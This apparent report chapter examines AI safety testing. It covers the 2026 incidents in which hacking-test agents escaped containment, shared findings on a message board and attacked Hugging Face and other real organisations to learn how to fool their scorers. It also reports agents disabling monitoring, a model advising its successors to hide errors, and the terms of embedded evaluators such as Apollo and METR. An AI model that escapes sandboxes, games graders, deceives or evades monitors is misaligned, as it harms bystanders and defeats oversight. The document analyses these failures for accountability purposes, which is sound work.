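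### How much the cases can prove

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra disproves the claim that testing only ever reassures people. Feffer and colleagues had found no abandoned release among their six exercises. The legitimation objection can survive in a weaker form, since testing might stop an occasional release and still make most releases easier to justify. A cancellation can even reassure people about the company's next release, because it suggests that somebody is willing to stop one. When Jain announced the decision, she also spoke of OpenAI's "extremely high bar" for safety.

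Nobody can use the table to estimate how often tests change a release, because developers like to publicise the occasions when they acted responsibly, critics look for the occasions when they didn't, and most findings probably interest neither. In a hypothetical year, testers report 40 serious faults to a developer. The developer announces that it fixed 5, critics discover that it left 5 others alone, and the remaining 30 never become public. The public record would be the same whether the developer had fixed only 5 of the 40 faults (12.5%) or as many as 35 (87.5%).

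An engineer may fix a fault the same day a tester finds it. Defenders of red-teaming hope for this result, but a system card may not mention it. Faults that a manager decides to tolerate can just as easily go unrecorded.

OpenAI's own staff reported the problems that delayed GPT-6 Astra and stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Staff have influence because they can start testing early, see unfinished versions and show their results to the people who decide. But managers can also ignore them, and the employees who complained about GPT-4o felt ignored. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR, told TIME that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees. She left in 2022 partly because she expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside.

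No outside evaluator in these cases is known to have stopped the release of a finished model. Apollo came closest with Claude Opus 4, helped by testing an early version. It got three days with a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra, which was too late for much retraining unless OpenAI was willing to delay the launch. SecureBio achieved more with GPT-6.2 Astra because it delivered preliminary results 18 days before the release and the fault was narrow enough for OpenAI to fix in that time.

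This record is awkward for both sides. Defenders of red-teaming can point to a cancelled launch, but employees brought that about, and their names reassure the public far less than those of the most trusted outside testers, who have mainly obtained repairs and disclosure. Both are worthwhile, and AISI's published results gave critics evidence against OpenAI's more cheerful summary. But little in this record suggests that a bad result from an outside evaluator would be enough to stop a dangerous release.

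## Tests that harmed people outside the laboratory

A test can also cause harm itself, before anyone decides whether to release the model. In the summer of 2026, AI models taking hacking tests attacked real computer systems whose owners were not involved.

Developers run these tests to learn how much damage a criminal could do with a model. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a made-up target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers often switch off the filters that would normally block hacking, to see what the model can do without them. The model has then been told to break into something and has fewer safeguards than the version customers would get, so it is important to keep it inside the test environment.

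| Disclosed in 2026 | Who ran the environment | Internet access | Whose systems or accounts the models targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | OpenAI | Off, but agents got round the block | Hugging Face, a customer of the cloud company Modal, four accounts elsewhere |
| 30 July by Anthropic | Irregular, a testing firm | On by mistake | Three organisations |
| 4 August by OpenAI | Irregular | On by mistake | One website |
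| Early August by Meta | Irregular | On by mistake | One company |
| 4 August by the UK AISI | AISI | On deliberately | Software maintainers and other users of GitHub, a site for sharing code |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how a test led to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other people. In early July, OpenAI gave a set of 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. Agents that got stuck on the 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved reached the internet and set up a message board to share what they found. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for internal systems.

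The agents gained nothing by it. Most already had the answers to their tasks but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they got them.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, six days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be cancelled and found that they already had been.

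OpenAI had earlier signs. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, and on 4 July heavy agent activity crashed an internal service. The managers who dealt with the crash didn't know about the message board, and the tests resumed after the repair. OpenAI also had software for monitoring models' reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

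### Six days on site

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI (2026) had said in July that its models broke in to get the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the models did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hiding the solutions better would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack.

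The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in the data. METR accepted no payment, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They could hardly have managed without it, because they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. AI agents did much of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

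Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. In the web version published by Redwood Research, the investigators say they can't rule out that the model lied to them, and worry that it described the attackers too charitably. Mother Jones quotes Greenblatt's later complaint that the agents' reports were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

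OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement left out the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the planned repairs. The investigators could describe what the agents did but had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI had been negligent.

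OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators state that, unless they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they add in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Here three AI evaluators describe a kind of pressure that the Gujarat trial could only suggest evaluators might feel.

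A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then "taking full credit for having an independent investigation". The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants more access, so that it can run every model involved and search the training data for similar behaviour in a thorough inquiry. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't run the main model, and its training was outside their remit.

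### One testing firm, several break-ins

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had broken into real organisations.

In four of the six runs, the model attacked the same company, which happened to share a name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's real data, and carried on after recognising that the system was real. In another run, a model published malicious software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the remaining run, a newer model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

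Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The earliest break-ins date from April, and Anthropic didn't discover them until late July. The two victims it had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

Irregular is based in Tel Aviv, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Meta model was told to hack a fictitious company and instead broke into a real one whose website used the same name. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website after a similar coincidence.

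Irregular stressed that none of this involved a sophisticated escape, but that means the firm had failed at something simple. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the security expert Matthew Mittelsteadt calls keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". Developers hire outside firms partly to catch what their own staff miss, but if they all hire the same firm, one mistake can affect all of them.

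### The UK institute's test

AISI had given the models it tested internet access for downloading tools, so they didn't have to escape to get online. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and ended the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

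### People who never agreed to take part

The maintainer lost time dealing with fictitious people during a government body's test. Nobody had asked permission from the maintainer, Hugging Face, or the companies whose names matched a fictional target's.

Professional penetration testers get written permission from the owner of a system before they attack it. The agreement normally sets out what they may attack, when they must stop and whom to call if something goes wrong. OpenAI says AISI meant to authorise attacks only on its simulated network, though AISI hadn't told the agents what they could do on the internet. Clearer instructions might have helped, but AISI had no authority over anyone else's systems, so it could protect their owners only by keeping the agents off those systems. Irregular could have prevented its clash of names by giving the target a web address ending in ".test", which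 internet standards reserve so that no real site can use it.

Universities generally require informed consent for research on human subjects, but an ethics committee can waive it if consent is impractical and the risk to participants is minimal. Nobody could get consent from everyone on the internet, so a hacking test with live internet access would need a waiver. The committee would presumably ask why the test needed that access and who would monitor it. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. An outside committee might have been just as slow, but AISI would have had to justify the risk to its members.

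The comparison is imperfect because the maintainer was a bystander whom nobody meant to study. Rules for handling dangerous germs may be a better guide, since they protect people outside the laboratory by requiring containment before work starts.

AISI describes what happened as "a controlled evaluation, not in ordinary use". The maintainer would have seen no difference between the two, because for outsiders a model with live internet access is already in use, even during a test.

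Testers who launch an agent that attacks a stranger may be more than complicit, because they are close to committing the wrong themselves, though they may have a good excuse if they took proper precautions. Harm to outsiders also belongs in the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers. In the case where testing prevented only 4 units of harm, a test that did more than 4 units of harm to strangers would outweigh the benefit.

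Several organisations shared the responsibility. Irregular ran the environment for Anthropic's tests, Anthropic wrote in the instructions that there was no internet access, and neither watched the runs closely enough to catch the mistake. Each might have assumed that the other had checked the connection. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to get things fixed, but it doesn't settle who should compensate the victims. The developer usually bears the most responsibility, because it knows the model best, chooses the testing firm and profits from the product. AISI chose to allow internet access in its own test, so it can't shift responsibility for that decision to the developers.

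### Whether the tests gave a useful warning

AISI argues that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed. Developers did learn that their agents would attack strangers to finish a task, and they had good reason to want to know this.

It is less clear that customers would otherwise have discovered this after release. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The warning matters more when people use models without these protections, including developers' own researchers and criminals who get round the filters. OpenAI expects open models, which anyone can run without the company's safeguards, to reach similar abilities soon.

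A test gives a warning only if someone examines what happened. For about three months, Anthropic's tests had harmed outsiders and the company had learned nothing from them. Testers can also look for this behaviour without putting outsiders at risk. AISI later found similar attacks in a simulated test of GPT-6 Astra. AISI may have needed the accident to know what to simulate, but that doesn't justify leaving tests connected to the internet.

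The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the models' power. That is hard to believe in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face announced the attack before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI.

### Repairs, and California's lawsuit

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on 23 July and promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on testing firms. AISI will no longer grant internet access by default, and Semafor reports that Irregular has cut it off entirely. In November, OpenAI also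 agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

Many of these repairs depend on monitoring, which models may interfere with. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

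California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance and that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta argues in the complaint that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He has called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. That figure comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during testing, so it is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders.

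The state wants a court to order monitoring and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant, a small sum for OpenAI. The state's demand that OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct could cost the company far more. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. The other disclosures support that objection, but they don't show that OpenAI's own precautions were adequate. No court has ruled on the claims.

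Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of escapes while assuring people that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. If he wins on this point, developers will take a legal risk when they use testing to reassure the public. That could make them test more carefully or say less about their tests. Because the state is relying partly on incidents that OpenAI reported itself, other developers may become more reluctant to report theirs.

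## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

After the attack on Hugging Face, the leading developers began offering to embed some outside evaluators, who work at the company for a time with some of the access an employee has. The developer gains credibility because a respected outsider can tell the public how its safety work looks from within. The benefit to the evaluator depends on the terms, which the two sides negotiated in the autumn of 2026 and partly published.

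### The September promises

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day to match him. Boise State Public Radio quotes Altman's phrase "employee-like access", and critics later held him to that standard.

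Some other executives were less enthusiastic. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but didn't want a handful of organisations to control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thought each company was responsible for its own safety and shouldn't release a product it had doubts about.

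Nvidia nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the other signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The accord is voluntary and seems to commit companies to less than Altman had promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could keep that pledge by sending documents to an auditor who never sees a model in training.

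When OpenAI announced its own programme in November, it said the work supported its commitments under the accord. thezvi points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's promise, and suspects the company of retreating from that promise to the accord's weaker commitments.

### Accenture, then METR

Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 18 September, with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes Anthropic's promise of access "comparable to an employee's", which would let Faculty's evaluators observe models during training and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

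Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, presumably including Anthropic's. Anthropic presents this work as an advantage, because the firm knows how customers use the technology. But Accenture could lose business if it wrote a damning report on Claude.

Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation itself. Under its own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially. A firm of Accenture's size could survive without this contract, but a consultant may want to please even a client it doesn't depend on. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, since it says that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". That would resemble the central fund that paid the auditors in the Gujarat trial.

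METR's terms took longer to settle. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, fearing for their trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds, citing a source familiar with the talks, that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about the limits on access. Anthropic announced METR's terms the next day, though nobody outside the talks can say whether the publicity helped.

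Under those terms, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. It can't veto METR's findings, though it can require cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can dispute the cuts in public without revealing what was cut.

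METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture, since the same evaluators may work for other companies. That worry is reasonable, as METR agreed to work inside OpenAI a month later. But a trade secret can also matter for safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read, anyone judging whether staff can monitor the model would need to know. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

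Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and can't publish without Anthropic's permission. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may extend SecureBio's rights afterwards.

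A developer with the right to refuse publication could avoid SecureBio's rule against removing unfavourable results by withholding the whole review, unless the agreement limits its grounds for refusal. In September Anthropic promised Accenture access comparable to an employee's, but by mid-October METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as at an early stage, with more limited access.

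### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to make the agreements, while thezvi thinks OpenAI deserves some credit because no one was forcing it to do anything. The lawsuit can't have prompted the agreements, since Transluce's announcement is dated 13 November, although OpenAI may have expected trouble.

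METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR can choose what to look for in that run, using saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. There is only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, which would examine the monitoring.

In October, METR proposed a broader assessment of the worst that a developer's agents could plausibly do. Ideally, its researchers would have had the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

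Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training runs and find and correct faults. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for the results. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less reason for confidence than an audit would, because Goodfire is mostly helping OpenAI do its own work.

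Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce sets out its terms in unusual detail and warns that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

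| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Models and data | Internal systems much like those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, saved training versions, code, training data | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
| Withheld | Customer data, legal documents, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Any further access that OpenAI declines to grant |
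| Staff and internal messages | Staff encouraged to share information as with a colleague | Approved staff, no internal Slack | Approved researchers, no internal Slack |
| Questions | Level of risk, incidents, company practices | Four agreed claims about subversion | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
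| Right to publish limits | Can dispute cuts publicly | Can explain restrictions and their effects | Can report refused requests and any effect of cuts |
| Money and other ties | Says it takes no money from AI companies | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | No payment, though OpenAI covers computing |

### The open letter's five conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 people published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It lists the minimum that embedded evaluations need "to be credible". The signatories, who disagree about much else, include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Joy Buolamwini of the Gender Shades project.

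The first condition is independence, which means developers shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, have other significant commercial business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. The letter doesn't forbid payment altogether, so Anthropic can pay Accenture and still comply. But if much of Accenture's consulting business involves Anthropic's models, Accenture fails this condition no matter how honest Faculty's staff are.

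The second condition is that developers embed several organisations with different expertise. OpenAI does well on this, with four evaluators covering training, monitoring, the quality of its tests and the inner workings of its models. But all four work on alignment and control, so this first phase leaves out subjects such as biological weapons.

Third, evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, subject to a time-limited review that cuts only certain kinds of information, such as trade secrets, private data and details that threaten security. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI ask it to cut "other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything Transluce sees. Transluce also can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which most need outside scrutiny because the public has no other way to learn about them.

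In exchange, Transluce does get useful access to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can give the committee its full, unredacted findings and take complaints to it directly. The letter calls for this kind of unfiltered contact with a company's board. The access helps if the committee is willing to overrule managers, but the public can't tell whether anyone has asked it to.

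The fourth condition is protection from retaliation. OpenAI can't punish Transluce by cutting its fee, because Transluce doesn't take one. But the two intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and the details aren't final, so Transluce could put that assessment at risk if it annoys OpenAI in January.

The last condition is that evaluators have as much access as highly privileged employees, except to data belonging to customers and other third parties. METR's terms at Anthropic come closest, though they also exclude model architecture, which the letter's exceptions don't cover. The terms at OpenAI fall well short, as Transluce itself says.

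AEF-1 is the letter's example of how to make such conditions more precise. The new arrangements at least give evaluators more time than the few days they got with GPT-6 Astra. Transluce has six weeks, or 30 weekdays before holidays, which is well over the standard's 20. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document its working conditions, which should make them easier to compare with other evaluators'.

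Several of the letter's signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, so it is partly a statement of what evaluators want for themselves. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, and Conrad Stosz of the AI Evaluator Forum, who also leads Transluce's governance work, both signed in a personal capacity. Eight weeks later, Transluce accepted less access from OpenAI than the minimum set out in the letter. It may have judged that limited access was better than none, but its decision also showed OpenAI that the minimum is negotiable.

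### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's pilot shows in more detail what a developer can offer and what it can hold back. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, a total of about 520 working days if they all work full time. The three investigators who visited OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face had 18 working days between them.

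Apollo wants to know whether models try to undermine the methods that developers use to align and control them, or to control their successors. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it argued that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence before it can safely carry on. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo assess these versions of them:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
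2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

To check the first claim, Apollo can read a model's actions and reasoning during reinforcement learning and see what reward it received. It might search for times when the model got a high score by deceiving the software that grades its work. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions a similar warning sign from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, when the model began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. Someone who tested only the finished model might detect this habit but would struggle to find out what caused it.

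The second claim is weaker than the one Apollo proposed in October. Apollo's version was that tests suggest a model has no propensity for subversion, while the agreed version is only that tests don't bring it out. The agreed version is easier to check, and it could also be true of a model that recognises the tests and behaves well until they are over.

The third claim depends on records of how OpenAI's staff and agents use the models. Apollo can't find a subversion attempt that nobody recorded, and the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack ran without reasoning monitors. If Apollo found no subversion in the records, it would therefore need to state how much internal use they cover.

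Much of the evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose a model attempts subversion three times and monitors have an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt. They miss all three 12.5% of the time. If they catch 90% of attempts, they miss all three only 0.1% of the time. In practice the misses wouldn't be independent, because a model that learned to hide its reasoning would probably hide it every time. Apollo can therefore conclude little from a record with no detected subversion until it knows how good the monitors are.

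### What Apollo can publish

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on the remaining three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential material, even when it is evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the cut affects the conclusion, but readers will have to take more of it on trust.

The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer who wanted to report a manager's mistake in confidence would have good reason not to approach Apollo.

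Apollo can't publish a claim based only on an employee's account, even if the employee is approved. It has to establish the fact independently or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. Suppose an engineer says that a manager dismissed a monitor's alert without reading it. If Apollo finds a log of this, it can report what happened, subject to the rules on confidential information. If it finds no log and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

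The attestation rule gives the company under examination a say in which of its employees' statements become public, even when the statements are true. The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can be wrong or hold grudges and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip as a finding. But a check by Apollo alone would also guard against that.

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that employees matter because they "help you find your blind spots". It seemed to her that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators could talk to staff at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. That answers part of her complaint, but an evaluator has to know whom to ask for, and reading internal messages is one of the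 best ways to find out.

### Whether it is better to be inside

The case for embedding evaluators doesn't require anyone to trust the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises the familiar problems of late testing and of models that recognise a test. It also points out that the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by prompting a model, and that a model might act long before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor.

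The Hugging Face attack supports the argument because an outside team waiting for a final version would never have received the research model involved. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders routinely review the whole later part of training, including the data, the rewards and how the developer responded to warning signs.

Evaluators working inside a company won't necessarily see more than its staff do. OpenAI's managers didn't know about the agents' message board, and an outsider with the same access could have missed it too. Outside evaluators have an advantage because they have time to look for trouble and no launch to prepare, so the number of people doing this work matters.

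Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks that whatever they fail to review won't appear in a press release. He still prefers the arrangement to having none.

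Staffing is the easier problem to fix. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their examiners, which a bank can't do. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while METR is there by invitation. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week because companies rarely volunteer for this kind of scrutiny.

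Mother Jones argues that OpenAI's programme isn't independent at all, because the company has the final say on much of what evaluators can investigate and gives each of them different terms. (Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The complaint about different terms is weaker, since someone studying the inside of a model needs different access from someone reviewing test results. The complaint about control is harder to answer, because evaluators who are free to reach any conclusion about the material they see can still give a misleading picture of the company if the company selected that material.

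thezvi accepts the start without accepting the claim made for it. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, but insists that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. That seems the most defensible position on the public terms. OpenAI's assessors will see far more than outsiders saw before, and far less than employees see.

### When an evaluator should refuse or leave

An evaluator can honestly accept a narrow task if everyone knows it is narrow. This becomes a problem when the result appears to support a broader claim. METR's first assessment at OpenAI, for example, covers one training run, and a good result would provide little evidence about the others.

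A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model's training taught it to deceive people, and that the fault is equally likely to lie in any of five stages. If an evaluator examines one stage perfectly and finds nothing, the chance that the fault exists falls only to about 17%. Clearing four stages in the same way would lower it to about 5%. In both cases, a headline could truthfully say that independent experts found no deception.

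If a developer agrees to four stages and later opens only one, the evaluator should therefore revise its public description of the work at once. It should leave if the developer won't allow the revision or keeps advertising the original scope. Apollo Research already has a rule that fits this case: it refuses work that would result in its research being misrepresented. The rule is only useful if Apollo decides beforehand how much access it needs to support each of its four claims. Otherwise the developer can reduce the scope gradually, without any single cut seeming serious enough to resign over.

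Evaluators have good reason to refuse the work at the outset if they won't be allowed to say what the developer withheld from them, because they then can't stop readers from assuming they saw everything. A developer's veto over publication is nearly as bad, although an evaluator might still accept one when giving private advice if the developer promises not to mention the work in public.

Bad findings are usually a reason for an evaluator to stay and publish, and so are disagreements over how serious a fault is, provided that the evaluator can describe the disagreement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. One ignored warning doesn't prove that findings have little influence, but an evaluator whose serious warnings never change anything should ask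 what the company gains from the arrangement.

An evaluator that leaves faces much the same problems as an employee who resigns, so an agreement should preserve the evaluator's right to describe the limits after leaving. Otherwise, the developer could announce that the pilot had ended and leave everyone to guess why.

The threat to leave is also less effective when a developer has several evaluators. OpenAI could lose one of its four and still truthfully say that independent experts work inside the company. Several organisations will notice more than one, as the open letter says, but they haven't yet held out together for a common minimum. At the end of September, Apollo Research wrote that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. By mid-November it had accepted less, while calling the pilot an ambitious first step.

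### Whether publishing the limits is enough

Apollo Research calls its freedom to explain the conditions it works under "meta-transparency", and considers it an essential part of the agreement. The early results are encouraging. Mother Jones and Boise State Public Radio drew some of their strongest criticisms of OpenAI's programme from the terms Apollo had published. Meanwhile, OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models". Because the evaluators had disclosed the limits on their work, journalists could compare the two descriptions within a day or two.

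However, disclosing restrictions is easier at the start of a pilot than at the end. The restrictions were the main news in November, but when OpenAI next launches a model, its capabilities will draw attention away from the evaluators' conclusions. The limits of those conclusions may appear only in an appendix or be left out, as Apollo's warning was from OpenAI's short safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. If the experiment on seals is a guide, a respected name will reassure some readers even if the limits are disclosed.

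Publishing the limits of an evaluation largely answers the charge that evaluators mislead the public or are complicit in a false claim, because anyone who asks can learn what the work can't support. It does less to stop a developer from benefiting from the evaluator's name among people who never check.

It also leaves the political dispute unresolved. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first step in slowing AI down, while CNA describes companies as pitching them as a way to develop AI safely "without slowing its development". The same six people could serve either purpose. Their findings might lead a company to delay a model, but their presence would help to prevent a slowdown if lawmakers dropped a stricter rule because outsiders were already working inside the companies, however candidly those outsiders described their access.

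The open letter calls embedded evaluation a complement to broader oversight, and Transluce says that it "cannot supplant" other forms of accountability. To give those statements practical effect, evaluators could ask for one more clause requiring developers to state the evaluation's limits wherever they cite it to customers, investors or lawmakers. A developer that wanted an honest assessment would lose little by agreeing.

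## What testers say about their own work

Academic interviewers and journalists, unlike Apollo at OpenAI, are free to publish an employee's unconfirmed account, and they usually withhold their sources' names. Their work is the best evidence of what testers knew and expected, which matters in judging whether testers are complicit. However, readers can rarely check what an unnamed source says.

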